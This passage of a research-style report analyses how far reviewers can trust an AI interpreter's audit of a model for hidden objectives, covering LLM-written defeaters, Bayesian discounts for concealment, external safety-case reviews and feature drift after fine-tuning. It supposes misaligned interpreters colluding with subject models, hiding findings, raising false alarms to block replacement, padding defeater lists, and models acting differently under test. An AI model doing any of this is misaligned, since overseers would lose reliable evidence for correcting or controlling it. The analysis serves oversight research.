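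If the claim were narrowed to "no feature in this dictionary has a label related to sabotage", the defeaters about the dictionary and the labels would instead apply to the next step, the inference from the labels that the model is safe.

### Defeaters written by language models

Listing defeaters for a whole safety case takes a lot of expert time, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. *CoDefeater* (2024) tested this on two safety cases. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) calls the result a preliminary success and reports that GPT-4 Turbo could write defeaters specific to a field, such as particular software bugs. Torin Viger, who describes the practical side in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (2025), worked with colleagues to have a language model write 171 defeaters for two industrial safety cases, one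 for a car's adaptive cruise control and the other for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN.

One of the better defeaters was that the CERN case relied entirely on one monitoring system to detect a dangerous loss of the particle beam. A weaker one was that the car's radar and machine-learning system was a black box, with no indication of which claim this affected.

Two safety experts gave each defeater 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three questions: what it claimed was wrong, where the problem lay and why it mattered. They often disagreed. Rohlinger and colleagues measured the experts' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which compares it with chance agreement, as the error-consistency measure does for pairs of models. The experts gave the same score for why the cruise-control defeaters mattered 56% of the time, about as often as expected by chance (kappa −0.02). The highest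 kappa on any question was 0.44.

Despite these figures, both experts thought most of the defeaters were good, though they disagreed about which. On that same question, one expert gave full marks to 55 of 75 defeaters and the other to 50. When two raters each give one particular score most of the time, chance agreement is high, so kappa can be low even if they agree fairly often. Still, a developer who wanted to keep only the good defeaters would get a different list from each expert.

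Rohlinger and colleagues therefore trained a program to grade defeaters, using those on which the experts had agreed. It reached an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match with the experts' grades. The program is useful for sorting a long list, but it learned from defeaters clear enough for two people to agree on. It also uses a defeater's similarity to the text of the safety case as a sign of relevance, so a defeater about something missing from the case might score badly even though it could be the most valuable on the list.

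Current models would probably write better defeaters than those in the 2024 study, but that might not answer a more basic objection from the safety researcher Patrick Graydon, whom Rohlinger and colleagues cite. He notes that some researchers now use "defeater" for hazards and failures of the system as well as flaws in the reasoning, and that a general search for defeaters may not replace proper safety analysis. A model could list many doubts about an interpreter's report without anyone having worked out how the coding agent could damage the company.

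### When the same kind of model raises the doubts

If a developer uses one family of models both to interpret the subject model and to write the defeaters, the safety case becomes partly circular. How much this matters depends on the defeater. Any capable model could point out that a dictionary may be incomplete, because researchers have often published that concern. A more useful defeater might be that a feature labelled "politeness" also activates when the model conceals an error. If the interpreter missed this, a model with the same training may miss it too.

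The safety case becomes more circular if a model from the same family also grades the defeaters or writes the answers to them. Models tend to grade similar models leniently, so the grader might accept weak answers. A misaligned model could also write hundreds of easily answered defeaters and omit the serious one, which would make the count of answered defeaters look excellent.

A developer can test how well models find errors in a safety case by planting mistakes in copies of it. For example, someone could change the text to claim that the interpreter examined every layer when the log shows that it skipped some. The developer would then compare how many of the mistakes are found by people and by different families of models. This would show whether a model can spot errors in the argument, but not whether it can spot a feature that the interpreter mislabelled. To test that, the developer would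 have to give the model reports in which the interpreter missed the flaw planted in a model organism, and see whether it questions the right labels. Until such tests exist, it seems best to use a different family of models to list the defeaters, and to have people add their own before they see the model's list.

### When a tidy safety case hides doubt

A safety case with every defeater answered could be more misleading than one with obvious gaps. After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, a review highlighted how a safety case can become a paper exercise that does little for safety (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*). Language models make this problem worse because they can write fluent answers to any number of doubts.

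People disagree about how much of the debate over doubts and answers a reviewer should see. Bloomfield and colleagues quote a colleague who calls a safety argument "a brief, not a debate". A finished case should have no unresolved defeaters, and some people think reviewers should judge it independently of its developers. But reviewers may want to know whether the developers considered the same doubts they have, so the software for Assurance 2.0 can show or hide the answered defeaters. For a finding from an AI interpreter, developers should probably show them, because many of the answers will themselves rest on AI work and reviewers need to see those answers to check them.

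Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, argue that rejected doubts can be as informative as accepted ones. They worry that developers can game an audit and project false confidence when nobody records how defeaters were handled. They derived 16 things to document from 46 papers and turned them into a standard card. A card for the incomplete dictionary would state who raised the doubt, their expertise, how they discovered it, which version and layers of the model it affects, why it matters, what risk remains after any remedy, and what should prompt another review. It would also include the arguments on both sides. This would make a vague answer easier to notice, though a language model could fill in the card as fluently as it writes the rest of the case.

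Other remedies change who looks for problems and when. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, thinks that a better process will help more than new notations or tools, and wants developers to look for ways the system may be unsafe. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes how the software company does this with eliminative argumentation, asking the engineer who writes the case to argue that the system is unsafe. People tend to find evidence for whatever they are trying to show, so an engineer with this task is more likely to find problems. An AI developer could similarly reward a team for each open defeater that outside reviewers judge to be serious, so that the team gains nothing from listing easy ones.

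Barrett and colleagues suggest comparing a safety case with outside sources and explaining anything surprising. If an interpreter finds no concerning features in a model, but all closely related models have some, the developer should explain why this model is different. They also treat a decision-maker's unease as a possible sign of a defeater that nobody has yet put into words.

There is little evidence about how well these remedies work. Gohar and colleagues tried their cards on two systems themselves and left studies with other users for later, and BlackBerry QNX describes its own practice. A developer could test the remedies by putting the same hidden flaw in several versions of a safety case and giving each version to different reviewers. Some would see only the polished argument, while others would also see the answered defeaters or the cards. If the extra material helped, more of the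 reviewers who saw it would find the flaw.

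## How far a reviewer should discount the finding

A list of open defeaters shows a reviewer why a finding might be wrong, but not how much to discount it. One way to calculate the discount is to estimate how often an audit would find nothing in a model with a hidden objective, and how often it would find nothing in one without. The difference between these two rates determines how much a clean report should raise the reviewer's confidence that the model has no hidden objective.

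### What a clean report is worth

Imagine a reviewer who thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. Statisticians call this starting probability the prior. An AI interpreter then audits the model. It misses 30% of hidden objectives and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound models. For 1,000 models like this one, the results would be:

| | Audit finds something | Audit finds nothing |
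|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective | 70 | 30 |
| No hidden objective | 45 | 855 |

The audit clears 885 models, of which 30 have a hidden objective, so a clean report lowers the probability from 10% to 3.4%. In general, if *p* is the prior, *a* is the chance that a model with a hidden objective gets a clean report, and *b* is the same chance for a sound model, Bayes' rule gives

P(hidden objective, given a clean report) = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

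The figure of 3.4% takes the audit at face value. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that the audit is uninformative, perhaps because the feature dictionary contains nothing relevant to objectives. An uninformative audit clears 95% of models whether or not they have a hidden objective. The value of *a* rises from 30% to 43%:

0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.43

A clean report then leaves a probability of 4.8%.

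Concealment does more damage. Set the uninformative audit aside, and suppose that if the model has a hidden objective, there is a 60% chance that the interpreter shares it or is otherwise inclined to hide it. The value of *a* becomes

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72

and the probability after a clean report is 7.8%. The audit has lowered the reviewer's estimate by about two percentage points instead of nearly seven, so most of the evidence is gone. With both problems together, the figure is 8.3%.

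### Which input matters most

All these inputs are illustrative. The miss rate is the only one for which researchers have much data, and 30% may be generous, since the best tool in AuditBench missed 42%. With that miss rate and no other problems, the result would be 4.7%. Changing one input at a time shows how much each one matters:

| Input | Range tried | Probability after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
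| Prior | 1% to 30% | 0.3% to 11.9% |
| Chance of concealment | 0% to 90% | 3.4% to 9.8% |
| Chance that the audit is uninformative | 0% to 50% | 3.4% to 6.8% |
| Miss rate | 10% to 50% | 1.2% to 5.5% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% to 20% | 3.3% to 4.0% |

The prior has the largest effect on the final probability, but the reviewer would be just as unsure about the prior without an audit. Of the inputs that describe the audit, the chance of concealment matters most and is also the hardest to measure.

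In this example, reducing the chance of concealment helps a developer more than reducing the miss rate. If the chance of concealment is 60%, halving the miss rate from 30% to 15% lowers the result only from 7.8% to 7.2%. Cutting the chance of concealment to 10% lowers it to 4.1%, even if the miss rate stays at 30%. A developer could do this by using an interpreter that is unlikely to share the subject model's goals.

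### Why alarms deserve a smaller discount

The same three assumptions give very different results when the interpreter reports that it has found a hidden objective:

| Assumption | Probability after an alarm | Probability after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| The audit works as measured | 61% | 3.4% |
| 20% chance that it is uninformative | 56% | 4.8% |
| 60% chance of concealment | 38% | 7.8% |

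Even in the last row, the reviewer's estimate almost quadruples after an alarm. It stays below 61% because an interpreter that often conceals hidden objectives reports fewer of them (28 per 1,000 models instead of 70) but still raises 45 false alarms. The reviewer's main worry is concealment, which doesn't apply to an objective the interpreter has reported.

People can also check an alarm, as they can any claim that something is present. Suppose a new experiment confirms 90% of real objectives and 5% of false alarms, and its errors are unrelated to the interpreter's. If it confirms the alarm, the probability that the objective is real rises from 38% to 92%.

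A false alarm does less harm than a false clearance, but a developer in a hurry has an incentive to question alarms and accept clean reports.

Most alarms may still be false. If only 1% of models had hidden objectives, 12% of alarms would be real at face value. A misaligned interpreter could also raise false alarms about a sound model, for example to stop that model from replacing one that shares the interpreter's goals. Reviewers should therefore investigate alarms without assuming they are true.

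The same distinction applies when a model comments on a safety argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. Any gap Claude identifies is worth following up, because people can confirm it. Its approval would be much weaker evidence, since a misaligned model would have a reason to approve.

### Combining the audit with behavioural tests

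A developer will usually also have results from behavioural tests. Suppose these miss 40% of hidden objectives and raise false alarms on 5% of sound models. If the two methods fail independently, clean results from both lower the probability of a hidden objective from 10% to 1.5%. But the objectives that the interpreter misses may also be harder for behavioural tests to detect. If the tests miss 80% of those, the probability is 2.9%. If the failures are independent but the chance of concealment by the interpreter is 60%, the probability is 3.4%, the same figure that the interpreter alone was supposed to achieve.

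Safety engineers call this a multi-legged argument, because each line of evidence is a leg that supports the same claim. In *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) worked out how much confidence a second leg adds. They took a simplified safety system with one leg based on testing and another on verification, and represented the evidence and its assumptions as a network of probabilities. In one plausible case, the second leg cut the remaining doubt by two-thirds.

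They also found that a second leg can reduce confidence even when everything in it supports the claim. This sounds impossible, but something similar can happen with audits. Suppose a reviewer starts with three possibilities:

- 90%: the model is sound, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm.
- 8%: it has a hidden objective that each test misses 30% of the time.
- 2%: it has a hidden objective and conceals it from every test.

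If the tests are otherwise independent, the probability of a hidden objective changes like this:

| Clean results in a row | Probability of a hidden objective |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 4.9% |
| 4 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 3.6% |
| 20 | 5.8% |

The first few tests almost rule out an objective that the model can't conceal. After that, each clean result makes concealment slightly more likely, because a sound model would sometimes set off a false alarm. If the false-alarm rate is 5%, only 36% of sound models would pass 20 tests in a row, but every concealing model would. A reviewer might reasonably conclude instead that the rate is lower than 5%. Either way, more tests of the same kind would not reassure the reviewer, who needs a method that this sort of concealment would not defeat.

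Littlewood and Wright did not claim that such reversals are common. More generally, a reviewer should ask which assumptions the legs share. An interpreter often reads activations recorded during behavioural tests. If the model detects those tests and acts differently in them, both legs may rest on unrepresentative evidence.

Anthropic's August report claims that severe misalignment that is pervasive and still unknown is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. It bases this claim on four subclaims, which draw on experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, the training processes used for these models, and the alignment assessment. The subclaims support only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them to reach "very unlikely" is reasonable if the four would fail for different reasons. But if experience with earlier models consists partly of alignment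 assessments that found nothing, a weakness in those assessments would affect two of the subclaims at once.

### The dispute over numerical confidence

In *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017), Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, both then at NASA, examined 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument. They found little evidence that any would give trustworthy results in practice. The methods' inventors had seldom tested them with experiments or past cases, and usually presented an example in which the calculation gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway showed that the methods could also give implausible answers, often after modest changes to those examples. They concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether a critical system should go into service.

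The figure of 3.4% has the same weakness, because it comes from an example with invented inputs. Nobody disputes Bayes' rule, and a single step is easier to check than a method that combines experts' ratings across a whole safety case. But reviewers must still estimate the chance of concealment themselves. One honest reviewer could put it at 5% and another at 60%, and a safety case that gave only the final probability would hide their disagreement.

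The calculation is more useful in reverse. Suppose a developer needs the probability of a hidden objective to be at most 1% after a clean report. With a prior of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the report is good enough only if

a ≤ 8.6%

Concealment and ordinary mistakes together must therefore cause no more than 8.6% of hidden objectives to be missed. A reviewer who thinks the chance of concealment alone is higher than this can reject the argument without estimating it exactly. The developer can also use this limit to see what it would have to show.

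### Conservative bounds and limits on use

Reviewers who distrust point estimates can use pessimistic bounds. An interpreter that finds all of 60 planted flaws probably has a miss rate below 4.9%, at 95% confidence. A cautious reviewer might treat that confidence as a degree of belief and assume that the interpreter misses everything in the remaining 5% of cases:

0.95 × 4.9% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 9.7%

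This exceeds the limit of 8.6% even before the reviewer allows for concealment or for differences between planted and natural flaws. The probability after a clean report would be 1.1%.

The cautious value to assume for an input depends on what the interpreter reported. After a clean report, the cautious assumption is a high false-alarm rate, which makes the report slightly less reassuring. After an alarm, it is a low rate, because a high one would give the developer an excuse to dismiss the alarm. Bounds don't help with an input that nobody can limit. If the reviewer has to assume that concealment is certain, for example, a clean report provides no reassurance.

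It may be simpler to limit what a finding can support. A developer could adopt rules like these before the audit:

- An alarm is enough to pause a deployment until people have investigated it.
- A clean report can support a decision that the other evidence nearly justifies, but cannot be the sole ground for it.
- A clean report never justifies dropping another check.

Such rules need no estimate of concealment and are hard to manipulate after the results arrive. But they are crude, because a much better interpreter would get no more credit than a poor one until somebody changed the rules. People could also disagree about what "nearly justifies" means.

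### Grades instead of numbers

Another option is to grade the strength of evidence in words, as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) does. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. The company reasoned that the model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances. Behavioural tests suggested that it fell short. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months.

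For each piece of evidence, they asked whether the results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. This is the comparison between *a* and *b*. They didn't publish numbers because the estimates would have been highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over to deployment. They used five grades: strong, moderate or weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation.

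For both stealth and situational awareness, the tests gave moderate confirmation that the model lacked the abilities they measured, but only weak confirmation that it lacked the abilities that matter in deployment. Readers can see that this discount comes from the step between test and deployment, but they can't tell how large it is or how strong the two weak confirmations are together. The two reviewers who did the grading found that it forced them to examine the evidence from different angles, but that the grades themselves were not directly useful.

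The reviewers did not assess confidence in the case as a whole because too many defeaters remained unanswered. One concerned Google DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers cited the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and a 2012 software error at the trading firm Knight Capital, which cost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither required stealth. The Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike example is enough to challenge the premise. If the premise is wrong, better test results would not fix the argument, so a reviewer should check the reasoning before calculating a discount.

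Their standards may have been stricter than the document deserved. They judged it as support for a deployment decision, but they had little contact with Google DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used it that way or meant it as research.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* also objects that the tests observed behaviour, while the safety claim was about what the model lacks internally. An AI interpreter could supply evidence about the model's internals, but reviewers would have to discount a clean report from it too. The paper recommends that reviewers form their own view of risks and weak points before reading the developer's. For an interpreter's finding, they could help themselves set the discount by writing down the prior and the chance of concealment before they see the report.

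### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had more access to a developer when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March. It received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026).

In May, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report on catastrophic risk from models that automate AI research. METR also considered evidence from its previous review and tried to indicate where its conclusions depended on nonpublic evidence. Readers who cannot see that evidence can discount those conclusions more heavily. METR published both the original review and the updated one, with an appendix on the differences.

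After Anthropic's August report, METR returned to the subject in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A single confidence figure for the whole report would have hidden that METR accepted the overall conclusion but disputed a claim that matters for what the company should do next.

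METR's review drew on a private version of the report and extensive internal data. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic's redactions also limited how precisely METR could report its own estimates. Outsiders who had only the public version should therefore have discounted it more than METR did, but they could not know by how much.

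The October review of the report's misalignment section was much lighter, drawing only on Anthropic's internal report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). In thezvi's summary, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk is low. Anthropic could veto publication or redact the review, but METR says that the company made no redactions and that the review's conclusions did not change before publication.

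A developer's veto over reviews creates the same problem as an interpreter that might conceal what it finds. If a developer would block half of all unfavourable reviews, readers who see none have less reason for reassurance than if every review were published, even if each published review is honest. A developer could remove this part of the discount by announcing each review when it begins and giving up the right to block it, while keeping the right to redact sensitive details.

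## Renewing the evidence when the model or the interpreter changes

METR's November review assessed models that Anthropic had in mid-July. By the time it appeared, Anthropic had released at least two newer models, Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and, according to Reuters, Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. If the safety case for Opus 5 had relied on an AI interpreter, Anthropic would have needed findings about the next model within 60 days of releasing Opus 5.

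Developers can save some work by comparing models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 says that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that it shows no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, published 57 days earlier, also compares that model with a more capable one. Such comparisons work better for abilities than for internals, because two equally capable models may have different features, so a finding about one is weak evidence about the other.

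Three kinds of change can void a finding:

- The developer retrains or fine-tunes the subject model. The finding may then be false.
- The subject model's use changes, for example because users hold longer conversations or the developer adds tools. The finding may still be true of the weights, but the model now meets situations that the interpreter never examined. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that memory, tool policies and workflows can alter behaviour even when the weights stay the same.
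- The interpreter's provider updates or withdraws it. Old findings don't become false, but the old miss rate may not apply to new ones.

### Whether features survive further training

Developers train a base model to predict text and then fine-tune it into a chat model. In 2024, Kissane and colleagues tested whether a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model also works on the chat model. Tsatsos (2026) recounts the results in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. On Mistral-7B, the base model's autoencoder preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance at predicting the next word, compared with 99.01% for an autoencoder trained on the chat model itself. On Gemma v1 2B, the base model's autoencoder reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

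Later work shows that a dictionary can transfer to a fine-tuned model even when its features change roles. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and chat versions of six models. Dictionaries trained on the base models did only about 7–8% worse on the chat models. But on the 13–17% of tokens where activations differed most between the two versions, only 10–50% of active features were shared. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly puts existing features to new uses.

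They then looked at how Gemma-2-2B refuses harmful requests. For both the base and chat versions, they picked the 64 features that respond most strongly to harmful requests compared with harmless ones. Only five features were on both lists. Removing a direction built from the chat model's list cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing one built from the base model's list cut it only to about 70%. This is one behaviour in one small model, but it is close to what a feature monitor has to track. A developer who chose features on the base model would have missed most of the relevant ones, even though the dictionary still worked.

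Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, measured how quickly fine-tuning changes feature activations in Gemma 3 1B. After fine-tuning on 2,000 examples of a reasoning task, activations in a late layer still had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the originals, where 1 means the same direction, but the similarity of the feature activations had fallen to 0.557. Fine-tuning on only 50 examples of tool use lowered the feature similarity to 0.873. The feature dictionary switches features on and off at a threshold, so a small shift in activations can change which ones are active. This may explain part of the drop, but a monitor that uses those features would be affected either way.

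Late layers seem the most fragile. In *DLM-Scope* (2026), base dictionaries transferred to a fine-tuned model at every tested layer except the deepest. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which retrained models repeatedly on their own output, also found that reconstruction worsened with depth in a Gemma model. Other measures of its features gave mixed results, and adapting the dictionary repaired only some of the damage.

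Developers could try to prevent drift instead of measuring it. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that after ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, one measure of similarity to the original model fell to 0.40. Penalising changes to the activations during training limited the drift. Anthropic's interpretability sketch rules out the related technique of using the learned features in training, because the model might learn not to trigger them. A penalty on raw activations may be safer, but a developer would have to test whether it is.

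### Probes and circuits

Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a model fine-tuned on another model's reasoning. The direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. If only the rotation mattered, a turn of 30° would leave

cos 30° ≈ 87%

of the separation between the two kinds of prompt. On the reasoning models the probes kept 88–98%, perhaps because a probe ignores any movement at right angles to its own direction. AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one, changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the main test.

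The probes' alarms were less stable than their rankings. With the same threshold, the same probes wrongly flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful on the base models and 38–68% on the reasoning models. A developer may therefore be able to keep a probe after an update but should recalibrate its threshold.

A change in how a model is used can weaken the evidence more than retraining the model does. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested deception probes on text in unfamiliar styles. On a model with 27 billion parameters, the probes scored 0.485, slightly worse than guessing. Training the probes on more varied text solved the problem, so a developer who expects new kinds of input can prepare for them.

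There is less evidence about circuits. Tsatsos cites a 2024 study in which the same components tracked the attributes of objects before and after fine-tuning, and a 2026 study in which how a model computed refusal depended on the post-training method. Safety training may therefore change the circuits that a safety case cites.

### Comparing a model with its predecessor

A crosscoder can learn one dictionary for two models, which shows the features they share and those that only one of them has. An interpreter could then concentrate on the features that are new. However, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that the standard training method makes many features look unique to the chat model when the base model has them too. These false alarms waste time, but it would be more dangerous to treat a feature as shared when its role has changed.

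The method can also compare unrelated models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trained a shared dictionary on a Llama and a Qwen model and used it to transfer a steering direction that researchers had found separately. The result is encouraging for developers who replace a model entirely, but one successful transfer doesn't show that every label carries over.

A less demanding check can run during training. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes passing a model's average activation on 115 neutral prompts through a fixed dictionary of 256 features at every checkpoint, and using the drift to predict misalignment. A dictionary this small can't show which labels are out of date, but the check could warn a developer to look further.

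If the developer trains a new dictionary, some features will disappear by chance. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on the same model from different random starting points. The features that reappeared carried most of the useful information, while the others mostly responded to rare surface patterns in text. If a deception feature vanishes after an update, the developer needs to know whether it was stable before. Training several dictionaries would show this, and *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that statistics from a single run can predict stability.

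### Validating the features or the pipeline

Anthropic's 2024 sketch lets the developer either label the features once on the base model and validate those, or validate the whole pipeline by repeating it on every model organism. The first option works only if the features are stable, and the refusal experiment is a reason to doubt that they are. At the least, the developer should choose the features of concern again on the finished model.

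Validating the pipeline gives the developer evidence for a procedure instead of for a list of feature labels. After an update, the developer can run the procedure on the new model and argue that the earlier tests still apply because the two models are similar, though that similarity needs its own evidence. This takes more work, but the labels will come from the new model. A sensible compromise might be to validate the pipeline for each new base model and use a quicker screen after each round of fine-tuning.

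### An update that changes 3% of the features

Suppose an update changes the meaning of 3% of one million features. The developer runs both versions of the model on the same text and flags features whose activity or effects have changed. If this screen catches 90% of the changes, the result is:

- Changed features: 30,000
- Flagged and relabelled: 27,000
- Silently wrong labels: 3,000

The risk from the 0.3% of labels that are wrong depends on how many belong to concerning features. In the earlier example, 200 of the million features were concerning. If the 3,000 features with outdated labels are concerning at the same rate, they include fewer than one concerning feature on average. But if the update changed how the model handles harmful requests, the rate could be much higher. At 1%, 30 concerning features would have outdated labels, three times as many as the interpreter originally missed.

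The errors also accumulate. With an update every 60 days, about 18,000 labels would be wrong after a year if each screen compared the model only with the previous version. The developer should instead compare it with the version that the interpreter labelled, which gives the screen another chance to catch changes that earlier screens missed. A screen based only on when features are active would still miss features whose effects have changed.

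To estimate how many changes the screen missed, the developer could have the interpreter relabel 10,000 of the unflagged features at random. The developer would expect about 31 of them to have changed. The developer might even be able to afford to relabel all one million, which would remove the outdated labels but not the interpreter's own mistakes. People would still need a screen to decide which labels to read, because an interpreter may word the same label differently each time.

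### When the interpreter changes

If the subject model stays the same, replacing the interpreter doesn't invalidate the old one's findings. People can still rerun the experiments behind a claim that a feature is present, and the miss rate that the developer measured for the old interpreter still applies to its claims that a feature is absent. The developer has to measure the new interpreter's miss rate before relying on its findings. If the new interpreter finds a dangerous feature that the old one missed, reviewers should also reconsider the old one's other claims of absence.

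Sometimes the subject model and the interpreter change together. A natural language autoencoder learns from one model's activations, so an update to that model may require a new interpreter. The developer should then test the new interpreter on the old subject model first. If the results contradict the earlier findings on that model, the difference comes from the change of interpreter, not the update to the subject model.

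When a provider withdraws an interpreter, nobody can repeat its search or ask it about a gap. The developer should keep a copy if it can, or run the old interpreter and its replacement on the same planted flaws while both are available. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) recommends similar precautions for AI evaluations, including fixed versions and change logs.

### How other fields handle change

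Manufacturers do update aircraft software after certification, although *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes it as frozen, in contrast to AI. They first carry out a change impact analysis, tracing which requirements, code and tests a change could affect, and then verify those parts again. Nobody can trace a change through a language model in this way, so AI developers have to measure the impact with something like the screen above.

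A medical device maker can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what risks they carry. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. An AI developer could similarly agree with a reviewer beforehand that fine-tuning needs only targeted checks if the screen flags fewer than 5% of features and the interpreter still catches an agreed share of planted flaws. Such a plan would not cover a new base model.

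*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) takes a similar approach to robots. Minor changes may need only targeted tests, but a change to the robot's core behaviour or to what it is authorised to do may require a new evaluation of the whole system.

### Dynamic safety cases

Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases for frontier AI in 2024. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes their system as linking claims to live measurements, called safety performance indicators, and partly automating revision of the case. For an AI interpreter, the indicators could include the share of activations from real conversations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct and the share of labels that change in a monthly sample. These would reveal some kinds of drift, but not a dangerous feature that the interpreter has always missed.

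More recent proposals focus on when to reopen a case. *R-BED* (2026) would give each authorisation an expiry date, a list of conditions that void it, and monitoring to detect them. It would hold reviews both at fixed dates and after particular events. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains that fixed dates alone are not enough, because reviews can come too late when much is changing and be unnecessary when little is. It suggests recording the assumptions behind each estimate, so that people can see which ones new information undermines. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* adds that an update reopens only the parts of the evidence whose object, conditions or assumptions it changes. Definitions and scoring rules can often stay, but claims about the model's outputs need new evidence after a material change.

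Developers have adopted some of this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models it has released and, for some risks, models it uses internally. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company will consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if post-training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. At Anthropic's pace this summer, three models could appear in six months, so revisions prompted by these changes matter more than the scheduled review. Other commitments are looser. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer as saying that its safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary".

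In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the reviewers wanted Google DeepMind to justify how long its case would remain valid and to state what observed behaviour would void it. They noted that the company was trying to improve some of the abilities whose absence the case relied on.

No published standard sets out what to rerun for an AI interpreter. The minimums below are a judgement based on the evidence so far and assume that the developer has kept full records.

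| Trigger | What it invalidates | Least that the developer must rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of the same base model | Labels, the list of concerning features, and alarm thresholds | The screen, new labels for flagged features and a random sample of the rest, the choice of concerning features, the thresholds, and a sample of planted-flaw tests |
| New base model | All findings about the old model | The whole pipeline, with new model organisms |
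| Longer conversations or new kinds of input | The claim that descriptions hold in deployment | Steering experiments and alarm tests on the new inputs |
| New tools, memory or permissions | The claim that descriptions hold in deployment, and the rating of what an error could cost | The risk rating, and tests of the complete system with its new tools |
| New dictionary for the same model | Every label tied to the old dictionary, and the figure for coverage | Labelling, selection of concerning features, and coverage tests |
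| Updated interpreter | Its measured miss rate, and any joint miss rate with a second interpreter | Tests on planted flaws that the developer has kept back |
| Withdrawn interpreter | The ability to repeat or extend its search | Saved experiments now, and tests of a replacement before the next search |
| Proof that the interpreter missed or hid a dangerous feature | Its absence claims, and all its unchecked findings if it hid the feature | The search, with a different interpreter |
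| Expiry date, with no other trigger | Nothing automatically | A check of each recorded assumption, and new labels for a random sample of features |
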